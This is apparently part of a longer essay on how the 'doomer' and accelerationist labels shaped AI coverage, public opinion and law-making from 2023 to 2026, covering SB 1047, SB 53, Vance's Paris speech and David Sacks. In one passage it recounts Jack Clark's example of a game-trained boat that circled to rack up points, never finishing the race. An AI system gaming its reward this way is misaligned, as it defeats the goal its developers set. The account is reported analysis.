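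Stronger evidence came in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn from nonprofit to business went to trial and the people involved testified under oath. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty, candor and resistance to oversight, CBS News reported. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 2023 memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He said he later backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. McCauley testified that directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them and whether the nonprofit board was really overseeing the business as the stakes for safety rose, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

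Safety did come into it, but largely through the question of honesty. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Even a director with no fear of extinction would have reason to object to a chief executive who misled colleagues about such a check. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about the company's change of structure, so the verdict did not settle why the board had acted.

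The witnesses had their own reputations to protect, and Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had failed. Still, people on opposite sides of the firing agree that the directors had stopped trusting Altman. Coverage that pitted doomers against accelerationists presented a dispute about honesty and control as one about how much people feared AI. It drew attention away from whether a nonprofit board could control a company whose staff could, within a weekend, threaten to leave, a question that mattered whatever anyone's p(doom) was.

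### A debate, four types and a film

The format of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, requires two opposing sides from the start. In June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it. The audience supported the motion by 67% to 33% before the debate and by 64% to 36% afterwards. The side that gains support wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though most of the audience still disagreed with them.

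The motion set no threshold for how likely a catastrophe must be to count as a threat, so two listeners who both put the chance at 2% could honestly vote on opposite sides. The vote does show that an evening of debate among four well-known experts changed the overall result very little.

Some people tried to get beyond two camps by adding more. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and early backer of OpenAI, described four in *Superagency* (2025), written with Greg Beato. His "doomers" fear that superintelligence will destroy humanity. "Gloomers" worry about lost jobs, bias and disinformation, and think the doomers are distracted by science fiction. "Zoomers" want to build quickly with few rules. Hoffman considers himself a "bloomer". Bloomers are hopeful but want the public to help steer the technology, and they favor releasing AI tools widely and in stages so that developers can learn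 from how people use them.

Hoffman's scheme improves on accounts with three sides because it separates boosters who want a free hand, such as Andreessen, from those who want some steering, such as Vitalik Buterin. But it still assigns each person one type, which doesn't fit people like Bengio, whose worries span two. The names aren't neutral either. "Gloomer" makes evidence that software discriminates sound like a mood, while "Bloomer", the name for Hoffman's own type, suggests flowering. Releasing AI in stages also works well for mistakes that people can correct, but doomers are worried about an irreversible one.

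The 2026 documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* tried to combine the two camps' views in one person. An "apocaloptimist" takes the danger of an apocalypse seriously and still hopes and works for a good result. Daniel Roher, who directed the film with Charlie Tyrell, was about to become a father and wanted to know what sort of world his child would live in. He interviewed people who expect disaster, people who expect an age of plenty, and the heads of leading AI companies.

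Unlike "doomer", the word doesn't suggest that someone has given up. But it is just as broad, since it fits both Altman and a campaigner who wants governments to shut down OpenAI.

### What the coverage contained

Critics of the press make opposite complaints. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* objects that journalists tell only two stories, that AI will save everyone or that it will kill everyone, and that the frightening one dominates. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage of AI was largely positive. Content analyses give some support to each complaint, depending on which outlets and months they cover.

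Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, examined 208 articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. The most common complaint, in 53%, was that AI did not work well enough. Most articles used the language of neither hype nor disappointment, though disappointment was the more common of the two. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned a fear of massive job losses.

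An article's tone was closely related to whom the reporter quoted. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. The choice of sources may not have changed the tone, since a reporter who sets out to write about a promising product will naturally call its makers. But the difference suggests that readers should check who is being quoted before they worry about whether a newspaper is optimistic.

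Vicsek and colleagues studied the last year before ChatGPT, so their results cannot show whether the press stayed calm afterwards. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared the six months before ChatGPT's launch with the six months after. The researchers collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India, and used software to label the situations each sentence about AI described, such as someone giving a warning.

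The number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, and the share with at least one description of danger or a related subject, such as crime or deception, rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The number of such articles therefore rose from about 50 a month to about 380, so regular readers would have seen alarming stories far more often, even though the average article had changed only modestly.

Two people then read 400 of the sentences that the software had linked to danger. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them before the launch and about two-thirds afterwards. In the others, AI might be fighting the danger, or the risk might be unclear. The readers saw only sentences that already contained the language of danger, so these figures don't show how much of all coverage was alarmist. Much of the increase came from concrete abuses such as fraud, but vague or very broad threats also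 rose, from about 15% of these sentences to about 30%. The period ended on May 31, 2023, a day after the statement about extinction, so it includes almost none of the coverage that the statement prompted.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in three newspapers, one each in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that reporters treated AI's arrival as unavoidable and its results as uncertain, and often compared it to nuclear weapons, rather than simply amplifying hype. Magalhães thinks this coverage still served the big technology companies, and that newspapers should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology. His criticism applies equally to stories about doomers and accelerationists, since both sides usually agree that very powerful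 AI is coming.

Findings from a few famous newspapers may not hold elsewhere. *AI hype through an African lens* (2026) examines how online articles add to hype, using 724 articles from 26 English-speaking African countries published between June 2022 and December 2023. Daily Maverick's *Hype and Western values are shaping AI reporting in Africa* (2025) calls for African media to go beyond hype and include more people in the conversation.

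Outlets' political leanings also matter, though they don't divide outlets into doomers and accelerationists. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos gathered articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to pick out 12,385 that described harms from AI and to sort the harms into seven kinds. For the United States they had 7,893 articles from 69 outlets, which they grouped by political leaning.

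| Harm | Share of articles in left-leaning outlets | Share of articles in right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental damage | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Deliberate misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Outlets on both sides often feared that AI would help their political opponents. Right-leaning outlets warned that it would "push a leftist agenda", while left-leaning ones warned that it would spread far-right conspiracy theories. When they wrote about the safety of AI systems, left-leaning outlets tended to stress unreliability. Right-leaning outlets, though closer to the party of business and deregulation, tended to stress the risk of human extinction.

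That last contrast comes from reading examples rather than from a count, and only about 460 of the American articles came from the most right-leaning group. Allaham and colleagues could also use only pages that were free to read, which excludes much of the quality press. A larger gap is that these researchers measured tone, topics and risks, but none counted how often reporters set a doomer against an optimist, as some did when covering the Altman firing.

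### Do stories about extinction distract people?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the AI ethics camp's complaint about distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. No one took part in more than one experiment.

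Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. In three of the groups, participants each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were about extinction, another's were about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

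The table gives the average effect of reading the extinction headlines, compared with reading nothing. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, we would expect three or four to look significant by chance even if no effect were real, so they also adjusted the results for the number of tests. "Clear" marks effects that remained significant after the adjustment.

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
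|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28, clear | – | +0.25, clear |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18, clear | – | +0.12, uncertain |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, no effect |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, no effect |

A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up by one point, so the extinction headlines had a small effect. They did not consistently make people worry less about present harms. The only sign of distraction was the fall in the second experiment, which did not recur in the larger third one. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought the present harms were more likely.

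The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry, so that fearing extinction must make them worry less about bias. They are weaker evidence about the effects of months of news, because participants read five headlines once. People who take paid online surveys may also react differently from other readers. The control group read nothing, so some of the effects might come from reading about AI rather than about extinction in particular.

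Critics could still argue that editors and lawmakers may neglect present harms even if the public remains worried about them, because front pages have limited space and legislatures have limited time. These experiments do not test that claim. Gilardi concluded, in a statement from the University of Zurich, that public discussion "shouldn’t be 'either-or'" and needs to cover both kinds of risk.

Stories about extinction don't seem to rouse people very well either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to picture exponential growth or to see themselves in a story about human extinction. Several of the researchers work for campaign groups that need an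 effective message, so they had good reason to want an accurate answer. But their finding is about persuasion and has no bearing on which danger is greater. Their claim that warnings of extinction had not produced a lasting movement also predates the surge of attention that followed a researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026.

### Is the public split in the same way?

Surveys find that many people are neither optimists nor pessimists about AI. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* reviews earlier American polls and reports that concern consistently outweighs excitement, but that a substantial share of people choose "equally excited and concerned" when pollsters offer it. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 10% were more excited than concerned,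 and 38% felt both equally.

Europeans also combine hope with caution. In a European Commission survey published in February 2025, more than 60% of EU respondents viewed robots and AI at work positively, and 84% said that AI's use there needs careful management. Since the two figures add up to more than 144%, at least 44% must have held both views. Wanting careful management is milder than fearing a catastrophe, but it still separates these people from the accelerationists, who see such caution as the mark of a "decel".

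Left-right politics doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most people in all seven countries wanted AI regulated. Participants then saw pairs of invented policies and chose one from each pair. The policies differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

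On average, people chose policies that put safety first about 56% of the time and policies that put innovation first about 44%. That 12-point gap was roughly four times as large as the gaps on the other two questions. It was especially wide in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, but in China it was too small to rule out chance. People who thought AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally favored safety more strongly. Whether they placed themselves on the left or the right made no clear difference.

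This is evidence against the idea that the public divides into the same two camps, but there are two reasons for caution. People can choose safety in a survey without losing a job or a new medicine as a result. Lundgren and Tallberg also pooled their seven countries to test the effect of ideology, and "left" and "right" mean different things in Brazil and Germany, so a real divide in one country could disappear in the average.

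Germany may be such a case. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed a June 2023 telephone survey that let 1,506 people call AI a risk, an opportunity or both. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on which parties people intended to vote for and on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate.

In the United States, worry about AI was once somewhat more common on the right. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 study, found the pattern its title describes. In a Pew survey the same year, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. By June 2025 the gap had closed, mainly because Democrats had become more worried, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited.

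The parties differed much more over whom to trust. In another Pew survey from 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. A Republican was president at the time, so some of that gap probably reflects feelings about the government rather than about AI. Both surveys came before the political fights of 2026, which may since have divided the parties over the technology itself.

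## 2024 and 2025: the labels enter law-making

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Until then, "doomers" and accelerationists had mostly argued without a legal text to refer to. People could now compare each side's claims about the bill with what it required, and see how much of the argument was about the bill's backers instead.

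### What SB 1047 required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model, or trained it further, took on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and cost more than $10 million. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told TIME in June 2024 that no existing system would qualify.

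Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety plan clear enough for an outsider to check. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, and could not punish employees who took serious concerns to the authorities.

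"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same acts would be crimes when committed by a person, and other harms of similar gravity. A first violation could bring a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and later violations up to 30%.

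The findings at the start of the bill mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but not extinction. However, one of the bill's three sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had released the 2023 statement on extinction. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) also praised a draft as a strong framework for oversight when a loss of control might lead to human extinction. So opponents had some reason to link the bill's origins to doomers. But Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for that sponsor, told KQED that people could support the bill without finding such scenarios plausible. Someone who worried only about attacks on the power grid, for example, could have supported it.

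### What opponents objected to

Many opponents of SB 1047 wanted the state to regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. Daniel Jeffries, who ran an AI startup, told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that practical laws would deal with uses such as autonomous weapons and voice-cloning scams. Developers cannot foresee everything that customers will do with a general-purpose tool. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, the bill's supporters answer that a terrorist group that fine-tunes a model will not obey California's rules on use. In such cases, the developer may be the last party that a law can influence.

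Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, feared that startups would have to pay lawyers and auditors to guard against what he called "purely hypothetical risks". The bill's $100 million minimum exempted nearly all startups, but it could still have hurt them indirectly by making larger companies more reluctant to release the models that many startups build on.

The hardest objection was that a developer cannot shut down copies of an open model that other people have already downloaded. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, argued that the shutdown rule would therefore destroy open-source AI. Yacine Jernite, of the open-source company Hugging Face, supported the aim of making developers more accountable but pointed out that researchers also train large models together in public or charitable projects.

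Wiener amended the bill several times. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the last major round of changes. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) examines which criticisms were based on a correct reading of the text.

| Criticism | Was it accurate? | Change to the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developers would have to guarantee that a model was safe | No. The draft asked for "reasonable assurance" and ruled out full certainty | The standard became "reasonable care" |
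| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | No. Perjury requires a deliberate lie | The penalty of perjury disappeared |
| Nobody can shut down every copy of an open model | Partly. The wording was ambiguous | The duty covered only models the developer controls |
| Developers would answer for other people's changes to a model | Yes, in the May version | Heavy fine-tuning made someone else the developer |
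| The state could act against careless developers before any harm | Yes. Supporters saw this as a strength | Fines required actual harm or an imminent threat |

The text changed after two inaccurate claims, just as it did after the accurate ones. The startup incubator Y Combinator had promoted the claim about jail, and Wiener called it "categorically false", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Removing the penalty of perjury was probably a small concession, since prosecutors rarely charge anyone with it. Brookings thinks the misreading of "reasonable assurance" helped bring about the weaker standard, but "reasonable care" also has centuries of court decisions behind it, so companies can more easily tell what the law requires.

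The change to enforcement mattered more. Brookings considers it the amendment that most reduced the bill's power to prevent harm, yet Anthropic, which accelerationists often call a doomer company, had asked for it.

Even after these changes, developers of open models still faced some legal risk. At the time, a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If someone then used the model in an attack, a jury might decide that the developer had failed to take reasonable care by releasing it without restrictions. The developer could have faced a similar claim under ordinary negligence law, so it is hard to measure how much the bill added to that risk.

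### Doomers, liars and donors

Much of the public argument was about the people on each side. Wiener compared the two sides to the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*, and admitted, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is." Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, responded to a list of supporters with ties to effective altruism with "EA just doing EA things." Reason's headline, *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, tied the bill to the mood of its backers, though the article discusses safety rules and liability.

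Supporters of the bill questioned their opponents' motives in return. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said that venture capitalists would probably have opposed the bill "irrespective of its content". *Lies and deception* accused a16z of making things up to avoid regulation. Astral Codex Ten suggested that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, might have opposed the bill because of her AI investments or because Wiener was a rival to her daughter, though it presented both ideas as conspiratorial. Hendrycks had also faced suspicion over a stake in an AI company worth about $20 million, which he gave up.

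Some of these charges were relevant to the argument. Li's article against the bill did not mention that a16z had invested in her startup, which readers would have wanted to know. But her claim about open models was partly right, regardless of who her investors were.

Both sides also accused each other of predicting doom. Critics of the bill forecast an exodus of AI companies from California. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who backed the bill, told The Nation (2024) that the collapse of progress that critics "doomsay about" would not happen.

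In its August letter to Wiener, by contrast, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) separated the bill from his motives. It accepted that he wanted to protect Californians but argued that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. The firm also ran a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development".

The camps were a poor guide to positions on SB 1047. OpenAI opposed the bill, although its chief executive had signed the statement about extinction. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had also signed, thought in June that such regulation was premature, but Anthropic moved towards support after the amendments. Elon Musk, usually a critic of regulation, endorsed the bill. Google and Meta opposed it, which is evidence against the "Baptists and bootleggers" view that large companies were behind it to keep out competitors. These companies were clearly not asking for the bill,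 although their opposition does not rule out every form of regulatory capture, because a company can oppose a rule that would hurt its rivals even more.

### What the governor vetoed

The legislature passed the bill in late August by large majorities. A poll whose wording both sides had agreed on found Californians in favor by 62% to 25%. Gavin Newsom, the state's Democratic governor, vetoed the bill on September 29.

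In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to judging a model's danger by its size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so a law about the largest ones could give people "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill did not account for whether a system was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and would apply strict standards to even a large model's most basic tasks.

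Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone thought the bill should cover small models, because opponents had spent months asking for them to be exempt. The argument for covering them could still be right. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a fixed threshold will miss more and more capable models. The bill would have let a state agency revise the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum cost would have changed only with inflation, so the bill would not have covered an equally dangerous model built for $50 million.

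An early draft came closer to meeting Newsom's objection that the bill covered only expensive models. It had no minimum cost, and according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it also covered models that could reasonably be expected to match those above the threshold. Legislators later added the minimum so that the bill would not cover small companies as computing became cheaper.

He did not attack its backers. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he told those who saw "no problem here to solve" that he disagreed. His repeated demand for evidence, in phrases such as "demonstrable risks" and "science and fact", comes closest to the doomer charge. It resembles Ng's complaint about hypothetical risks, but it concerns evidence rather than the sort of person who worries.

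Newsom may have had reasons that he left out of his veto message. Astral Codex Ten suggests that he was returning a favor to Ron Conway, a technology investor who had helped him survive a recall election in 2021. Its sources were anonymous and on the losing side, so this is only a suspicion. Still, Newsom had presidential ambitions and plenty of reasons to avoid a fight with his state's richest industry.

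Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had criticized the bill, responded to the veto by calling the AI safety movement broadly "techno-optimist" and "pro-science". He proposed splitting the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, transparency rules and whistleblower protection. Wiener took a similar approach in 2025 with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also protects employees who speak up, but it has no mandatory audits or shutdown rule. Supporters quoted in a California State Senate release used the optimists' vocabulary, and one said that smart guardrails "supercharge" innovation.

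Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. The new law still uses 10^26 calculations as a threshold and reserves the heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He had objected to judging models by their size, but he evidently accepted a size threshold when the duties were lighter.

### Vance in Paris

Officials in Washington were starting to use the labels in their speeches. On February 11, 2025, three weeks after taking office, US Vice President JD Vance addressed an international AI summit in Paris. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, had been about safety. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

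Vance made four main points. He wanted American AI to remain the world's standard, thought excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, opposed ideological bias and censorship in AI systems, and promised AI would make workers more productive without replacing them. He criticized the European Union's rules on online content and privacy, and urged Europeans to approach AI with optimism. The speech's best-known line, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," came in a passage about electricity and chip factories.

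Most of Vance's speech was about policy, and listeners could check or dispute its claims. Small firms do find Europe's privacy law expensive, for example. Vance also made a version of the regulatory capture argument, advising governments to ask who benefits when a huge company requests safety rules. "Hand-wringing," however, describes the worried person's temperament. Vance did not estimate the danger or give a reason to think it small, and a country can test its AI models while it builds power plants.

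In his speech at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, JD Vance never used the word "doomer", and near the end he said that not all concerns about safety "go out the window". He also described a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and compared AI to weapons that are dangerous in the wrong hands and valuable in the right ones. The comparison accepts that people may misuse AI but leaves out the fear that nobody will be able to control it.

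Supporters liked the change in attitude as much as the program. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called the vision "bold and optimistic", and R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the rejection of precaution. Deseret News (2025) reported that Vance declined to sign the summit's final statement. Whereas the US objected to too much caution, Britain declined to sign partly because its government thought the statement did too little about national security.

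### David Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used the label more openly. In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. Sacks replied at an Amazon conference in June that he thought AI would replace parts of jobs more easily than whole ones and could raise economic growth to 4 or 5%. He also blamed a "doomer cult" for exaggerating job losses and favoring restrictive rules, according to Struyk in *Trump AI czar hits back at 'doomer cult' and mass-unemployment fears*.

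Sacks's economic argument did not depend on the insult, and he conceded that some students and workers would need retraining. But "doomer" now covered a forecast about unemployment, which most economists would treat as an ordinary if alarming prediction. Amodei also believed that AI might cure cancer, which does not fit the description of him as a member of a doomer cult.

In August Sacks wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, set out his four reasons:

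- The leading models performed about equally well and kept overtaking one another, so no single system was racing ahead.
- Open models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, which spread power around.
- General models left room for many startups to build specialized products.
- Models still needed people to give them context, check their work and set their goals.

Sacks's four factual claims count against anyone who expected one company's AI to improve itself explosively by the summer of 2025. They count much less against people who expected trouble later, or who thought several competing companies might be more dangerous than one because none could slow down without falling behind. Sacks himself wrote that the situation was ideal "right now". His observation about how much prompting and checking models needed has become outdated faster than the other three.

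In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. In his comparison, the child turns on the light and finds only a pile of clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature". As an example, he described a boat in a computer game that OpenAI had trained to score points in 2016. The boat never finished the race because it could score more by circling and hitting the same targets, even though it repeatedly caught fire.

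Clark called himself an optimist about both the pace of the technology and people's ability to align it, but said he was also "deeply afraid". He defined technology pessimists as people who think AGI is impossible, a definition that excludes Eliezer Yudkowsky. Clark ended by saying that he loved the world and humanity, which is optimism in Chesterton's sense. His mild policy advice was that AI companies should listen to the public, and that the public should force them to share data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems.

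Sacks answered on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of scaring people as part of a strategy of regulatory capture, and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. He did not discuss Clark's boat example, or whether developers understand their systems well enough to predict them. But Clark had also speculated about motives, saying that many people "desperately want to believe" AI is harmless and that some were spending huge sums to convince everyone else.

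Sacks's accusation was partly testable, since a rule meant to shut out startups should burden them. A week later, Amodei pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempted smaller companies from its main requirements. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the accusation. Anthropic could still benefit from regulation, because a company with a reputation for safety may attract customers when safety is in the news.

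In November Sacks said a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. He relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports her estimate that a small group of donors had spent more than $1 billion on existential risk. The donors included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and the convicted cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz funded, gave by far the largest share.

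The concentration of money matters because agreement among many apparently independent institutes is weaker evidence if they share a donor, and a researcher who depends on that donor may hesitate to disagree. But the $1 billion also paid for technical research, some of it at AI companies, so it did not all go to publicity. Buterin, one of the supposed funders of doom, had also written an essay called "My techno-optimism".

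As evidence that the money had changed opinions, Sacks cited a survey in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The gap alone doesn't show what caused it, and the polling firm Ipsos had found a similar one, 78% to 35%, in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The American figure had risen slightly over the years when the propaganda was said to be changing opinions.

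Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, also replied to Roytburg. He said that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, not the extinction scenarios that the billionaires talk about, so if donors had paid to shape the public's fears, they had not produced the ones they wanted. Open Philanthropy replied that it saw enormous potential in AI as well as unprecedented risks.

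### The ban on state laws

The administration's allies had meanwhile suffered their clearest defeat over AI, on a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The ban was part of President Trump's large tax and spending bill, which the House of Representatives narrowly passed in May 2025. Struyk noted that the ban would have covered laws against hiring discrimination and sexual deepfakes. Supporters, including Sacks and several large technology companies, were reasonably concerned that a startup might have to follow fifty sets of rules and that states could in effect make policy for the whole country. Opponents replied that Congress had no national rules ready to replace the state laws.

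Opposition to the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws crossed party lines. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors. Child-safety campaigners feared losing laws on chatbots and deepfakes, and Tennessee's musicians wanted to keep a state law against copying their voices. Amodei called the ban too blunt. Steve Bannon, a nationalist and former adviser to Trump, fought it alongside progressives who disagreed with him on most other issues.

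Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to save the ban by tying it to federal money for the states and then by shortening it to five years. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to the shorter version but then withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the ban. The margin was larger than the actual opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once it was clear he had lost. The ban had already failed by then because too many Republicans would not support it.

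The label "doomer" was of little use against this coalition, because it was hard to persuade anyone that a Republican governor or a country singer belonged to a cult of effective altruists. Most of these opponents also had a specific state law in mind, so they argued about what the ban would do. The dispute continued in December 2025, when Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

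### Money on both sides

The fight also moved into elections. In August 2025 a group called Leading the Future announced more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Joe Lonsdale of the *American Optimist* podcast, and Conway. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Meta set up its own political funds.

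In November two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, launched a rival network called Public First to support candidates who wanted safeguards. They hoped to raise about $50 million. Leading the Future was also run by one strategist from each party. Both organizations planned to back Republicans and Democrats, so the new money divided politicians by their position on AI regulation rather than by party.

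These funds give the camps their first permanent staff whose job is to defeat the other side. They also give politicians a reason unrelated to the evidence to adopt or avoid a position. A legislator who thinks a particular audit rule is sensible may still expect to lose an election by supporting it.

### Labels, interests and party

The participants' interests and backgrounds explain how these disputes ended at least as well as the labels do, and all of the participants might have acted the same way without the labels. OpenAI and Google would have had to pay for SB 1047's audits. Vance represented a government that wanted American companies to escape European fines. Sacks came from an industry that had long disliked regulation.

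Newsom vetoed the first of Wiener's two bills and signed the second, although their sponsors overlapped and critics connected both to the same movement. The label stayed roughly constant while the text changed, which suggests that the text mattered. But this is only one comparison, and other things had also changed. Newsom had received a report from his own expert panel, and Anthropic clearly endorsed the second bill after giving the first only guarded support.

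The public documents can show which arguments led to amendments, but not how the labels affected legislators' decisions before anyone wrote a draft, such as which experts they declined to meet or which proposals a sponsor dropped for fear of sounding like a doomer. Even legislators who had never heard of either camp would have had to decide when to act, and would still have disagreed honestly about it. In 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning from an international report led by Yoshua Bengio that acting on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared.

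## 2026: insiders' warnings and the charge of defeatism

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 21, 2026, White House adviser David Sacks warned that in a "fit of pessimism" the states could pass 1,200 different AI laws and the United States could "lose the AI race". He had complained of a "doomer cult" the year before. *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026) reports that Sacks again cited the survey that had found far more optimism about AI in China than in the United States.

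Having to obey 1,200 laws might well slow companies down, whether the legislators were pessimistic or optimistic. The survey gives little reason to think that a hopeful public helps a country lead in AI, since the United States had the strongest models even though far fewer of its people were hopeful. Support for limits also extended beyond Sacks's opponents. In December, Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a halt to data center construction, and Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, had asked for more restrictions on it.

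### Two companies claim the middle

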